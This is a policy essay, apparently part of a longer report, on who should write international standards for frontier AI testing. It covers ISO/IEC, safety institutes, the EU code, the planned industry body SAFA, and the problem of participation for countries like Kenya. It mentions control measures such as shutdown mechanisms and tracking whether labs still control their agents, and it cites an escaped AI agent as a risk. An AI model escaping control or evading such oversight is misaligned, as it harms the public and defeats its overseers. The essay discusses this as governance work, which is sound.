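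Embedded evaluators are the most promising answer so far. Mowshowitz welcomes them, but in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* he argues that the laboratories have not provided the full employee-like access they promised, because they have trade secrets to protect. He also suspects that required risk reports would be easy to game, and points out that Anthropic wrote a separate framework for California's law alongside its existing policy. The same could happen with research logs, since a company may come to treat a form it uses only for the regulator as paperwork. A standard would do better to give evaluators the dashboards that managers already rely on.

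### Clauses about rivals

The companies' frameworks also let them loosen their own safeguards. OpenAI's 2025 framework allowed it to adjust its requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI would first have to confirm that the risk had changed, announce the adjustment, and stay more protective than the other developer. Anthropic's 2025 policy also allowed it to lower its safeguards if another developer was passing a threshold without equivalent ones, on the grounds that Anthropic's own contribution to the risk would then be small. Anthropic dropped its unilateral commitments to pause altogether in February 2026, according to The Next Web's coverage of a November statement by the company's critics.

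Such clauses have some justification, because if a dangerous ability is already on sale elsewhere, one company's restraint protects few people and loses it the revenue that pays for its safety work. But they rely on the company's view of a rival whose internal practices it can't see, a problem OpenAI itself complains about. A company could relax its safeguards because of a rumour, and its rival could then relax its own in response.

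Shared records would make such mistakes rarer. A standard could also require a company to tell the regulator before using the clause, and to give the regulator time to deal with the rival first. This would work between two companies in California, but it would do little about a rival in a country that has not adopted the standard.

### Governments that refuse to slow down

OpenAI and Anthropic both called for an international organisation in June 2026. OpenAI's *Governance of superintelligence* (2023) had already proposed an international inspection authority, and it also suggested that developers could agree to limit the growth of frontier capabilities to a certain rate each year. Nobody then had a good way to measure that rate, which is roughly what capability indexes and perplexity are now supposed to provide.

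Governments have shown little enthusiasm for slowing down. In *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, Alberto recounts that President Trump rejected a slowdown after Amodei's first essay, saying "whoever wins AI wins". China called the essay a "Cold War playbook", and the state newspaper Global Times described it as an attempt to hold back China's AI. This suspicion is understandable, because Amodei wants to negotiate with China over safety while denying it advanced chips.

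How much a country would lose by slowing alone depends on its lead. Amodei estimates that US laboratories are rarely more than six to twelve months ahead of Chinese models. If each 90-day wait shortened that lead by 90 days and Chinese companies did not wait, two to four waits would eliminate it. The actual loss is probably smaller because the older model keeps working during the wait. Still, the risk of losing the lead is why Amodei considers a full pause infeasible and thinks chip controls belong in the same package.

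Others want governments to go much further. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026) reports that Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders have a bill to ban AI too powerful for humans to control. The entrepreneur Brivael Le Pogam has the opposite objection, that Amodei would give officials a kill switch over AI without explaining who restrains those officials. His remark appears on Freedom Bunker, which mostly republishes other outlets. A measurement standard can't settle this dispute, but reliable figures would improve the arguments on both sides.

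A government can also accept measurement while refusing everything else. A president who wants to win an AI race has good reason to want to know how fast the laboratories are moving and whether they still control their agents. OpenAI's June 2026 policy blueprint comes close to this arrangement. Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Offers A New Policy Blueprint* recounts that CAISI would treat recursive self-improvement as an urgent priority and develop standards for independent assessments of it, but could only recommend changes to a model, not block it. The company would then still decide whether to slow down, even after a regulator had seen from the company's own figures that it should.

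## Choosing who writes the standard

Formal standards committees, government institutes, AI companies and groups of willing states have all started or offered to write down which tests a company must run, what it must record and whom it must warn. So far only the European Union's code of practice has combined detailed rules, quick drafting and a regulator that can punish companies, and it covers only models on the European market.

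| Route | Time to write | Who decides the text | Power to enforce |
|---|---|---|---|
| SC 42, the AI committee of ISO and IEC | 18 to 36 months | national standards bodies, one vote each | none |
| INCITS, a US standards committee | no publication date yet | members from companies, government, universities and civil society | none |
| Network of AI safety institutes | about a year, judging by its July 2026 guidance | government specialists | none of its own |
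| Industry body (SAFA) | planned launch by early 2027 | Google, OpenAI and Anthropic at first | not settled |
| EU code of practice | about nine months | independent experts | the Commission can fine companies under the AI Act |
| Declaration by states and companies | weeks or months | the signatories | none |

### How an ISO/IEC standard is made

ISO writes AI standards together with the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC), through a joint committee called SC 42. Roberts and Ziosi (2025), in *Can we standardise the frontier of AI?*, counted 45 participating countries and 25 observers. A standard normally goes through six steps:

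1. **Proposal.** A national standards body, such as Britain's BSI, suggests a project. The participating countries vote for about 12 weeks. Two-thirds of those voting have to agree, and at least five countries have to offer experts.
2. **Drafting.** A working group of those experts writes the text. This step varies most in length.
3. **Committee draft.** National bodies send comments for at least eight weeks, and the working group has to deal with each one. If the disagreements are serious, it produces another draft and the committee repeats the step.
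4. **Enquiry.** Every member country of ISO and IEC can vote, usually for 12 weeks. The draft passes if two-thirds of the participating countries that vote are in favour and no more than a quarter of all votes are against.
5. **Final vote.** If the working group has made technical changes since the enquiry, countries vote again for about eight weeks.
6. **Publication.**

The consultations and votes alone take at least 40 weeks if a draft needs all of them. Abstentions don't count, so a small minority can block a text. If 15 of the 45 participating countries abstained at the enquiry and no country outside the 45 voted, eight votes against would block the draft. This gives a large company a reason to place its staff on several countries' committees, and some of Roberts and Ziosi's interviewees said that big technology companies do so.

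ISO projects run on timetables of 18, 24 or 36 months. Work on Singapore's proposed standard for testing text systems began in September 2025, so the standard would appear between March 2027 and September 2028. The earlier date is plausible because the document is a technical specification, which skips the enquiry stage and needs approval from only two-thirds of the committee. ISO uses technical specifications for subjects on which experts don't yet fully agree.

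Even 18 months is a long time for a standard that includes numerical thresholds. If algorithmic efficiency improves sixfold each year, a compute threshold that was right in the first draft will be about 15 times too high after 18 months and 216 times too high after three years.

ISO and IEC do have shortcuts. A national body can send an existing standard straight to the enquiry vote, and an approved outside organisation can do the same with its own specification. The Linux Foundation, which hosts the Appia Foundation, used this route in 2021 for a format that lists software components. Roberts and Ziosi think the shortcuts are still slow relative to the pace of AI development, and warn that lighter scrutiny makes it easier for companies to capture the resulting standard.

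### What 50 standards experts said

Roberts and Ziosi interviewed 50 people, including members of formal standards bodies, people from competing industry groups, and officials and companies that use standards. They asked about one case, standards to make language models fairer. The interviewees respected the formal bodies' procedures but described four problems:

- Few companies adopt the AI standards that already exist, partly because industry groups and government institutes publish overlapping documents.
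- Standards committees are used to settling technical questions and have little practice with moral ones. One interviewee said that a standard based on a common US test for discrimination in hiring would be illegal to use in Britain.
- Taking part is expensive. One interviewee estimated that a newcomer needs more than 18 months to become comfortable with the process. Another contrasted people whom technology companies pay to work 80 hours a week on standards with civil society experts who struggle to find five.
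- The process is too slow, and attempts to open it up have made it slower, because new members reopen questions that the group had nearly settled.

The study concludes that formal bodies should stick to "trailing-edge" matters, where practice is established, and leave "leading-edge" ones to specialised partners such as AI safety institutes and industry groups. A fixed format for test reports, with a separate list of tests that the institutes keep up to date, would fit this division.

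One alternative is to bypass ISO, as the internet's engineers did. ISO tried to write internet standards but lost to the Internet Engineering Task Force, a newer and faster group. Companies wanted common internet standards because computers can't connect without a shared protocol. But a language model works without a safety standard, and Roberts and Ziosi argue that companies therefore have less reason to write a strict one unless somebody outside pushes them.

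Roberts and Ziosi chose fairness as an illustration and don't claim that it represents every AI issue, but I expect the division of labour to suit frontier risks at least as well overall. Countries disagree much less about helping someone build a biological weapon than about what fairness requires, so moral questions should cause less difficulty. Speed is probably a worse problem for frontier risks, because researchers have studied bias for many years but have only just started measuring how much of a laboratory's research its own AI agents do.

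### The American committee

INCITS, a US standards committee accredited by the American National Standards Institute (ANSI), started a more specialised project in 2026 to develop a framework for managing the risks of the most advanced general-purpose models. ANSI's *Help Shape Standards for Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) invites companies, officials, academics and civil society to join. The Frontier Model Forum, a group founded by Google, OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, supports the project.

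A national committee can finish a standard without persuading 45 countries, and the United States could then submit it to ISO and IEC through the fast track. Other governments would vote on a text that Americans had already written, perhaps with the help of most of the frontier companies. That would save time, but a country that wanted changes would have less chance to get them than in an ordinary ISO project.

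### Government institutes and CAISI

OpenAI's preferred mechanism, the network of AI safety institutes, would put government specialists in charge of writing the standard. These specialists have run joint tests and know how the testing methods fail, and they can revise their guidance without a formal international vote. Roberts and Ziosi report that ISO has had only weak links with the institutes, which is odd given how well their work would fit together.

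CAISI, which OpenAI wants to lead the work, already tests models for the US government. ETV Bharat's *Google, OpenAI And Anthropic May Launch AI Safety Body By Early 2027* (2026) reports that industry insiders doubt CAISI has the expertise or money to examine increasingly complex models. Some of these insiders are planning SAFA, so they have a reason to judge CAISI inadequate. A staff shortage could explain the US absence from the network's third joint exercise, but a policy decision could explain it just as well.

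The network also has no power over companies, and many of its members have little power over them in their own countries. *Guardrails for growth* (Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, 2026), a House of Commons committee report published in November, lists ten gaps in British protection against AI risks, including the lack of statutory powers to get access to models. Although Britain's institute is among the most experienced in the world, it still depends on developers to give it access voluntarily.

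On 10 November, the Australian government announced plans for a regulator that would impose "significant penalties" on frontier companies that break mandatory safety rules, with the Australian AI Safety Institute giving technical advice. Piper Alderman's *Mandatory AI Safety And Security Protections For Frontier AI* (2026) notes that there is no draft law, start date or threshold for deciding who is covered yet. If the plan goes ahead, Australia could turn the network's guidance into legal duties without making the institute's scientists enforce them.

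### The EU code of practice

The European Commission instead had independent experts write its code, with comments from nearly a thousand participants. The experts took a little over nine months, from September 2024 to July 2025, about half of ISO's shortest timetable.

Signing the code is voluntary, but companies must meet the AI Act duties behind it either way. Those that sign can use the code to show that they comply, while those that refuse have to show this some other way. European standards bodies can later replace parts of the code with formal standards. They are already adopting some ISO/IEC standards to support the Act, but they judged others inadequate, so European and international standards will probably differ in places.

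The EU's code is more useful to drafters of an international standard as a source of text than as an institution. Australia and Japan have no vote on how the EU amends it, and the United States is unlikely to accept rules for American laboratories written by European officials.

### From Hassabis's proposal to SAFA

The plan for an industry body began with *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*, published on 14 July 2026 by Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind. It proposed a US standards body modelled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private non-profit that regulates US brokers. FINRA is funded by its members' fees and supervised by a government agency, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC).

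According to The Tribune's *US could set up Standards Body to regulate frontier AI models*, the AI version would choose benchmarks that define a frontier model and update its tests every quarter at first. Laboratories would voluntarily submit models up to 30 days before release. Once the tests had proved reliable, models would have to pass them before release in the US market. The body could also coordinate a slowdown. TechCentral's *The plan to stop AI from breaking the world* reports that companies would provide most of the money, but independent experts would hold a majority on the board.

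The heads of Microsoft and OpenAI welcomed the idea, and Elon Musk called it a good starting point. Amodei wanted something stronger. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) describes his proposal as a government agency modeled on the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) that could block a release from its first day. According to Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy's *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*, the White House was soon reviewing a FINRA-style plan that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had helped develop.

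The plan went no further than a draft executive order, which failed to win enough support inside the administration, according to a report by the technology news site The Information, relayed by Stan (2026) in *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI*. A Chinese account of the same report, 李 (2026), in *谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织*, adds that Meta's Mark Zuckerberg and Nvidia's Jensen Huang had publicly opposed the plan. The White House then told Google, Anthropic and OpenAI to agree on standards among themselves before the government did more.

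The result was SAFA, which the three companies hoped to launch by the end of 2026 or early in 2027. Its planned work has four parts:

- supporting tests by outside organisations before a model's release;
- writing rules for how developers report safety and security incidents;
- spelling out how laboratories should carry out the safety promises they have already made;
- accrediting auditors.

In September, the working group had still not decided whether SAFA would test models itself or how it would divide that work with CAISI. For senior posts, it was considering Sriram Krishnan, a former AI adviser to President Trump, and Arati Prabhakar, who ran the White House science office under President Biden. Meta and many open-model developers would probably be outside the first round of evaluations, although SAFA's standards could apply to them later if their models became capable enough. Some people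 in the industry worry that this would shut competitors out of drafting the standards. In early December, there was still no public sign of a launch.

SAFA would probably have the best technical knowledge of any of these bodies, because its founders build the models. It could also move quickly. But the plan drops the government agency that would have supervised the self-regulator in Hassabis's proposal, and without that supervision the comparison with FINRA no longer works.

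### What governments have agreed to

On 21 September, the day OpenAI published its proposal, leaders of 20 countries and the president of the European Commission issued a joint statement, *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026). They asked companies for mandatory testing before release and independent evaluation, and governments for common standards and shared incident reports. They also asked UN members to explore an institution that could set standards, verify compliance and call states together when models cross capability thresholds. A day later, Stanciuc (2026), in *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call*, counted 21 countries.

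The first signatories included Australia, Canada, Germany, Kenya and Singapore, five of the ten countries that OpenAI named as partners for its mechanism. These five were asking for mandatory pre-release testing on the same day that OpenAI ruled out mandatory pre-release review as part of the standards. Anyone drafting standards from OpenAI's outline would have to deal with that disagreement almost at once.

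The statement itself sets no thresholds and founds no agency, as Hindustan Times' *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* (2026) points out. Matthias Spielkamp of AlgorithmWatch, a German campaign group, objected that a global agreement will take years, while the EU and the United States could already act against companies under existing laws, including those against hacking (cash.ch, *Staatschefs fordern strenge Kontrolle hochentwickelter KI*). He is right that enforcement need not wait, but existing laws don't specify how two countries should compare their test results.

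France brought companies into the next agreement, the Paris call of 9 November. Signatories promised a common framework for evaluating models, a shared public collection of non-sensitive results and closer agreement on how to classify incidents. Developers promised to have ways to shut down models under their control, including during training. They also agreed to support independent evaluation "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk", which leaves companies considerable room to decline it.

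Two government copies of the Paris declaration list different signatories. The Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) names six states: Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, the Netherlands and Norway. It also lists ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft, Mistral AI and Hugging Face. The Dutch government's copy, *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (Government.nl, 2026), adds Japan, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom. Leaders of those three countries attended the meeting, but the shorter list is more likely to be right because press reports also give six states.

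The United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign the declaration. Stanciuc (2026), in *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call*, reports that CeSIA, a French AI safety group, thinks the declaration is too weak, and notes that it sets no shared limits on risk. That criticism is fair, but the promise to publish results in a standard format is at least easy to check by seeing whether the shared collection is still empty in a year.

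Google signed the Dumfries House Principles, ten principles for responsible AI that Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft and Nvidia also accepted. The Ditchley Foundation, a British nonprofit, drafted them in about two months of negotiations, according to LaCasse's *UK secures latest AI safety pledges from major frontier model developers*. Companies can agree on principles quickly partly because they can leave the difficult details for later.

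### What the large powers want

At the UN Security Council on 23 September, the US science adviser, Michael Kratsios, opposed a global regulatory body. Hürriyet Daily News (2026) reports that he wanted governments to build their own expertise and cooperate by sharing best practices. That position is compatible with OpenAI's network of institutes, which would share methods and leave the law to each country, but not with the UN institution in the joint statement.

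China's ambassador, Fu Cong, called for stronger regulation, emergency response mechanisms and cross-border cooperation. Earlier in the summer, China had asked for a global AI organisation open to every country instead of one led by the US, according to ITPro's *Google DeepMind boss Demis Hassabis issues call to action on AI safety*. Any mechanism that runs through CAISI would therefore be hard for Beijing to accept, even if its technical content is sound.

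Britain's foreign secretary, Ed Miliband, told the council that protecting the public could not be left to technology companies. Britain will make AI a central topic of its 2027 presidency of the G20 group of large economies. At the Paris meeting, its prime minister, Andy Burnham, offered the expertise of Britain's AI Security Institute. Libnanews' *International security of the AI* (2026) reports that Japan's prime minister, Sanae Takaichi, also supported technical exchange there but stressed that countries could take different approaches to oversight.

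ISO/IEC is the only route in the table through which the United States and China already write AI standards together. This is a strong reason to use it for the less urgent parts of the standard despite the delay, but the urgent parts can't wait that long.

### The comparison with aviation and finance

OpenAI's comparison with aviation and financial stability is accurate about the international bodies, but it leaves out the powers that national authorities use to enforce shared standards.

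| Body | What it does | What happens to a firm that refuses |
|---|---|---|
| International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO) | a UN agency that sets standards for aircraft, crews and accident investigations | nothing directly; countries apply the standards |
| FAA | certifies aircraft in the United States | it can refuse a certificate or ground the aircraft |
| Financial Stability Board | coordinates finance ministries, central banks and regulators | nothing directly; its members act at home |
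| FINRA | writes and enforces rules for US brokers | it can fine, suspend or expel the firm |
| SAFA, as planned | writes standards for frontier laboratories | not settled |

The Financial Stability Board is the best precedent for OpenAI's case. It has no legal power over its members, but its recommendations carry weight because those members can change a bank's rules or close it in their own countries. A network of AI institutes has a similar structure, but most of its members can't even demand access to a model. Giving the network more authority would do little about this, because national parliaments would first have to give the powers to their own institutes or regulators.

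AI also lacks an equivalent of aviation's rule on crash investigations. The country where an airliner crashes normally leads the investigation, and the country that built the aircraft has a right to take part. Under a similar rule, Australia would have led the inquiry into the Medicare breach with a right to the relevant evidence, and US officials would have joined it. Instead, the company responsible told Australia about the breach, and Australia then reviewed it.

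FINRA is also a poor match for SAFA because SAFA would have less power to discipline its members. A US broker that deals with the public generally has to belong to FINRA, so expulsion can end its business. The SEC approves FINRA's rules and hears appeals against its decisions. FINRA also has more than 3,000 member firms, so it can punish any one of them without much risk to itself. SAFA would start with three founders. If it expelled one, it might lose a third of its money, and the expelled laboratory could carry on selling its models.

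Hassabis's original plan would have fixed part of this by making the tests compulsory in the US market. It would still have had little power over a Chinese developer that did not sell there, and TechCentral notes that he didn't explain how the body would make Chinese companies submit their models.

### Dividing the work

Different bodies can write different parts of the standard. ISO and IEC are well suited to the parts that change slowly, such as definitions, the contents of a test report and the form for an incident notice. The institutes could start using drafts of these immediately and send corrections to SC 42 as they find problems. The institutes should also keep control of the list of tests and the capability thresholds, which change faster.

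An industry body could contribute software, test environments and knowledge of how agents fail. It shouldn't decide how much risk the public has to accept, or have the final say over who is fit to audit its members. Governments should make those decisions because they can lose an election over them. Poorer countries need more than a formal vote to have any influence on the result.

This arrangement has its own problems. The two documents can contradict each other, and companies will then follow the weaker one, so the ISO standard should state which institute's list applies and from what date. The standards bodies also need a regular way to hear from the institutes. Two industry and research groups, MLCommons and the Partnership on AI, already have formal links with ISO and IEC's AI work. The network of institutes could ask for the same status now, without waiting for the US, China and the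 EU to agree on who should lead.

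## Making participation possible for countries without frontier laboratories

Kenya belongs to both of the main international groups working on AI standards. KBC's *Kenya Joins Inaugural International AI Safety Network in San Francisco* describes it as the only African founding member of the network of AI safety institutes, and Neon Vagabond wiki's *SC 42* lists its standards bureau, KEBS, as a participating member of ISO and IEC's AI committee. But Orembo (2026), who sits on the technical committee drafting Kenya's AI policy, writes in *Why the Global AI Safety Agenda Cannot See African Harms* that the country still needs the technical capacity to evaluate imported frontier systems. Most countries without a frontier laboratory have the same problem.

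### The argument from unequal capacity

A government that lets its hospitals or banks use a frontier model should know what the model can do, but few governments have the specialists and access needed to find out. If a standard specifies how testers work and what their reports contain, a government without a laboratory can rely on a report from a government that has one. Common standards are supposed to help in this way with the uneven expertise that OpenAI complains about.

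Suppose Kenya's health ministry wants to use a frontier model to translate doctors' instructions into Swahili. It should check whether the model could help someone break into a hospital network, which could be tested in London about as well as in Nairobi. It should also check whether the translations are right. Orembo reports that the UN's scientific panel on AI described machines mistranslating antibiotics as insecticides, and no test in English would catch such a mistake. Relying on tests done abroad therefore works well for dangers that are the same everywhere, but badly for those that depend on language or local institutions.

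Countries where few people use AI still need evidence about its risks. The International AI Safety Report 2026, cited in The Standard's *Kenya moves towards AI policy*, puts adoption across Africa, Asia and Latin America below 10%. But an escaped AI agent can enter a Kenyan government website whether or not Kenyans use the model behind it.

### What a country has to supply itself

| Need | What others can share | What Kenya has to supply |
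|---|---|---|
| Staff | training, visiting specialists | a few people who can read a test report and advise a minister |
| Computing power | rented machines in any country | a budget |
| Access to models | results and logs from another institute | its own agreement with a developer, if it wants to run its own tests |
| Accredited testers | a competent laboratory abroad | a rule on whose certificates count |
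| Tests in local languages | software and a common format | Swahili speakers to write questions and check the grading |

Computing power is probably the smallest obstacle to testing frontier models, although it is a very large obstacle to building them. In the institutes' 2025 hacking exercise, agents had ten attempts at each of 119 tasks. If each attempt used the full 2.5 million tokens, the exercise would use about 3 billion tokens and cost about $15,000 at an assumed price of $5 per million. Even tests a hundred times as long would cost $1.5 million. However, a tester who pays for ordinary access to a closed model can't switch off its safeguards without the developer's permission.

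Kenya also has to decide for itself how much risk to accept, and it needs an office that responds when something goes wrong. *The AI "owners" are in and out of control* (Görgen, 2026) reports that OpenAI told Australia about the Medicare breach through a public mailbox. A developer might not know which Kenyan office to notify. Capital FM's *Kenya moves to regulate AI, but who will call the shots?* describes separate oversight plans from the ICT ministry, the data protection commissioner and a senator who wanted a new AI commissioner.

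### Accepting results, testing jointly or building an institute

Accepting another country's test results is the cheapest arrangement. Kenya would need a list of institutes whose reports it trusts and two or three people to read them. But it would inherit any mistakes in the tests and depend on others to send the reports. Görgen describes a commitment that AI executives signed at the White House on 29 September, under which outside auditors would report to a committee of each company. According to Mark Zuckerberg, that committee is the company's own board. No public authority would receive the reports, so the United States would have nothing to pass on to Kenya.

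Kenya could contribute Swahili speakers to joint testing while a larger institute supplied the software. The speakers' work would matter because automatic grading missed some harmful answers in the institutes' language exercise. The exercises have mostly used open-weight models, which Kenya can download without permission. But staff are scarce, and CSIS's *The AI Safety Institute Network* warned in 2024 that joint work takes staff time, capacity and possibly money. A country with two specialists might have to commit both to one exercise.

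A national institute could choose its own questions. Constantin reported that OpenAI named Kenya and India among the countries with institutes its mechanism could build on. For Kenya, this seems overstated. The national strategy of March 2025 promises local safety standards, conformity assessments and safety audits, but only "potentially" an AI risk and safety institute, according to *Kenya’s Efforts in AI and Implementation Plan* by CIPIT, a research centre at Strathmore University in Nairobi. The five-year strategy would cost 152 billion shillings, or about $1.19 billion, half of it for infrastructure. Capital FM found no dedicated allocation for it in the 2026/27 budget. In December a Senate committee recommended dropping the AI bill until the country has a national policy, according to Whitehead (2026), in *Kenyan Senate Committee Recommends Shelving AI Bill in Favour of National Policy*.

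An institute would also need developers to cooperate. Kenya signed a declaration with Anthropic in September that covers safety, evaluation and local languages, according to KBC's *Kenya, Anthropic advance responsible AI collaboration*. Whitehead (2026), in *Kenya Signs Responsible AI Declaration With Anthropic*, reports no funding, computing power or timetable. If the cooperation goes ahead, Kenya will learn how to evaluate frontier models partly from a company whose models it has to evaluate. That is better than no training, but the training should also include another institute's methods.

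Kenya could combine several arrangements: accept foreign results on hacking and weapons, join tests that involve language, and keep a small permanent team to read reports and handle incidents. For a full laboratory, Orembo's proposal of a regional institute under the African Union seems more realistic than one in each of 54 countries. It would pool scarce experts, although somebody would still have to pay for it and negotiate access with the developers.

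### Who takes part in standards work, and at what cost

*The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025), from the UN's telecommunications agency, the ITU, says that civil society groups, smaller companies and many delegations from the global South lack the money and time for standards work. It adds that staff of big technology companies have disproportionate influence. Its evidence for this is the 80-hour week that one of Roberts and Ziosi's interviewees described, so the two reports are not independent.

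Committee papers from the Bureau of Indian Standards, which list volunteers for SC 42's working groups, show how a standards body finds its experts. One Infosys employee was contributing to a technical specification. Another Infosys employee and an engineer from Engineers India had offered to help but then stopped responding. An expert acting in a personal capacity was working on an Indian proposal, and an employee of ABB India was editing India's study on guidance for generative AI. Despite its huge software industry, India depends on volunteers whose employers may need them for other work.

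Someone who gives five hours a week to a 36-month project will spend about 780 hours on one standard, or four to five months of full-time work. The direct cost is modest, but nobody has set the money aside. If a full-time expert in Nairobi cost $60,000 a year (an invented figure), including travel to two committee meetings, that would be about 0.025% of the planned annual spending under Kenya's AI strategy.

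Funding also affects whom an expert listens to. The International Science Council's *Kenya AI* (2026) finds that most funding for AI research in Kenya comes from foreign grants and multinational companies. A Kenyan academic on a standards committee may therefore depend on funding from a company with an interest in what the standard says.

### Attempts to widen participation

Singapore used the April 2026 meeting of SC 42 to train its neighbours. IDM's *Singapore pushes global GenAI testing benchmark* (2026) reports sessions on AI standards for member states of the Association of Southeast Asian Nations (ASEAN), and others for national standards bodies on applying ISO/IEC standards in governance. It was the committee's first full meeting in the region, which would have made attendance cheaper for neighbouring countries. Workshops on applying standards are useful, but they prepare people more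 to follow standards than to change them. The number of ASEAN experts who later edit a draft would show progress.

Eswatini has just over a million people. On 27 October its standards authority and AICE Africa, an AI governance organisation, opened a centre to train auditors and regulators. allAfrica reports that the partners propose a laboratory to test AI systems against international standards while taking account of African languages and infrastructure. The centre will start with the authority's own internal operations, and certification will have to wait for validated test methods, qualified staff and accreditation. The two standards it plans to use, ISO/IEC 42001 and ISO/IEC 23894, cover how an organisation manages AI and its risks. An organisation could meet both without anyone testing whether its model can hack a bank. For most local uses, though, careful management may be a more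 pressing need than that kind of testing.

The UN's scientific panel widens participation in producing evidence. *AI Will Affect Everyone's Future. Its Governance Can't Belong to a Few* (Finlay, 2026) describes a panel of 40 researchers from different regions, which all 193 member states established. *Kenya joins global elite shaping artificial intelligence rules* (Orwongo, 2026) reports that Kenya helped to set it up. The panel publishes assessments rather than test methods. Finlay, who runs the Partnership on AI, wants to link it to the network of institutes so that they can jointly define what to measure.

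In April 2024 the Kenya Bureau of Standards (KEBS) also released its own draft standard, the *Code of Practice for AI Applications* (2024), for public comment. A national code like this can cover local uses of AI, but it can't make a foreign laboratory share its test results.

### Do shared standards turn most countries into rule-takers?

Orembo recounts that at the UN's first global dialogue on AI governance in July, a delegate from Pakistan objected that a small group of countries and companies was writing the safety standards. South Africa's representative wanted frameworks that reflect conditions in developing countries. Costa Rica's science minister said that when AI infrastructure is concentrated, the evidence about its risks is too. On that view, Kenya may get excellent reports on the dangers that concern the US and British governments, but very little on those that concern its own.

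OpenAI's language gives the critics some support. Mint's *OpenAI seeks US-led framework for global frontier AI standards* quotes the company as saying that leading now will determine "whether the United States shapes the global AI framework". Altman's forum would reserve the technology for countries and companies that take part and follow the rules. Görgen makes a similar complaint about the laboratories' planned standards body and the White House commitment, which most of the world had no part in discussing.

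Even researchers sympathetic to the institutes have proposed leaving most countries out of the most important decisions. *The Role of AI Safety Institutes in Contributing to International Standards* (2024) compares three possible groups of standard-setters:

| Group | Speed of response | Legitimacy | Expertise | Example of a suitable standard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ten countries and the EU, which signed the 2024 Seoul Declaration | high | low | high | safety thresholds for frontier models |
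| The United States and China, perhaps with the other signatories | medium | medium | high | incident response plans |
| All members of SC 42 | low | high | low | shared methods for interpreting models |

No African, Latin American or South Asian country is in the Seoul group, so Kenya, for example, could vote on how to interpret models but not on how dangerous a model is allowed to be. Including more countries could slow agreement, and a threshold that takes three years to agree is of little use. But setting thresholds involves deciding how much risk the public should bear, and Kenyans would bear some of that risk.

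According to C5N, OpenAI replied that standards let more people outside the laboratories help shape the technology and provide clear principles that don't depend on each laboratory's practices. Governments would also choose whether to adopt them. At a discussion summarised in Digital Watch's *Setting the Rules*, one speaker argued that open standards bodies let smaller firms rely on shared standards instead of building their own risk-management systems. The same reasoning could apply to small governments.

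I think this reply is right about the alternative. Without a common standard, Kenya would mostly have to rely on developers' own claims, whereas it can at least read and criticise a published method. The argument about the freedom to refuse is less convincing, because a country that can't test models gives up its best evidence by refusing, and under Altman's plan it might also lose access.

Orembo's broader objection is that a model can pass every frontier test and still do harm where officials use it badly, as with a credit score that shuts out informal workers or a welfare system that offers no appeal. Published reports also do little good if no court, regulator or newspaper can act on them. A frontier standard can't repair those institutions, and adding that task would make it unmanageable. But it can require each report to state which languages and uses the testers left out, so that nobody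 mistakes a pass in London for approval of a hospital system in Kenya.

### Votes, money, publication and test data

A country with nobody to read an ISO draft will probably abstain, so having a vote matters less than it appears to. It would be more useful to let each member of the institutes' network add a test to the shared list. Kenya could then submit a set of medical instructions in Swahili, and every developer under the standard would have to run it.

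Whether a country can use such rights depends on funding. Paying one expert in each of 40 countries $100,000 a year would cost $4 million. Frontier developers could easily afford this, but governments should choose the experts and a neutral body should pay them. Otherwise, the companies will be buying votes. Orembo also wants a place for civil society groups, which often see harms before officials do. ISO lists 28 outside organisations that work with SC 42, including the European Commission and the European Trade Union Confederation, but no African regional body. The African Union could apply to join them.

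Free publication is the easiest choice to get right. ISO and IEC sell most of their standards and depend partly on that income, but government institutes don't rely on such sales. If the institutes publish their methods for free, a Kenyan university can check or adapt them without a subscription.

Access to test data is the hardest to arrange and probably matters most, because Kenya can't tell a sound foreign result from a faulty one without the test logs. Logs of tests on translation or ordinary refusals could go to every participating government. Logs that show how to break into a power grid can't be shared that widely, but Kenyan specialists could read them at a partner institute, under the same secrecy rules as the institute's staff.

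## How a voluntary standard becomes a condition of selling

A government with a sound test report still has to decide whether the developer may sell the model. The bodies that might write a frontier standard can't make that decision for it. But a voluntary standard can determine whether the model can be sold once a law, a regulator, a large customer or an industry group starts to rely on it.

### Four routes from a document to an obligation

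The most direct way to make a voluntary standard a condition of selling is to name it in a law. Australian consumer law names published standards for bicycle helmets, and a shop that sells a helmet meeting none of them breaks the law. The people who wrote the standards didn't have to agree to this and can't prevent it.

A law can also reward companies for following a standard by presuming that they have met the law's requirements, which is called a "presumption of conformity". European law sets general safety requirements for helmets, and regulators presume that a helmet made to the European standard EN 1078 meets the requirements that the standard covers. A maker with an unusual design may ignore the standard, but then has to prove that the helmet is safe in some other way, which costs more and may fail. Most makers therefore have good reason to treat the standard as compulsory. *Mapping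 General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) leaves out voluntary industry commitments because the organisations that issue them have no mandate to govern, but it makes an exception where there is a presumption of conformity.

Buyers can demand a standard by contract. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology publishes a list of security requirements, SP 800-171, which has no legal force over private companies. But Pentagon contracts require suppliers that handle certain sensitive information to follow it, so a company that ignores it can't do that work. Outsiders may be unable to find such conditions, since governments often regulate military AI through unpublished documents. Insurers can have a similar effect. If every insurer that covers hospitals excluded claims involving uncertified models, hospitals would stop buying those models even though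 no law forbade it.

The last route is membership. OpenAI said in September that it would build a voluntary standards effort with other laboratories "with or without government support". If SAFA is the result, a bank may ask why a developer hasn't joined. Altman's proposed forum would go further, because only participants would get the technology. According to SiliconANGLE, the idea came up at a G7 summit in France, where executives from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind discussed common standards with world leaders.

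### Would these be licences?

OpenAI says that its proposed standards would not be licences. Whether that stays true depends on the route.

| Route | What a developer loses by ignoring the standard | Is it a licence? |
|---|---|---|
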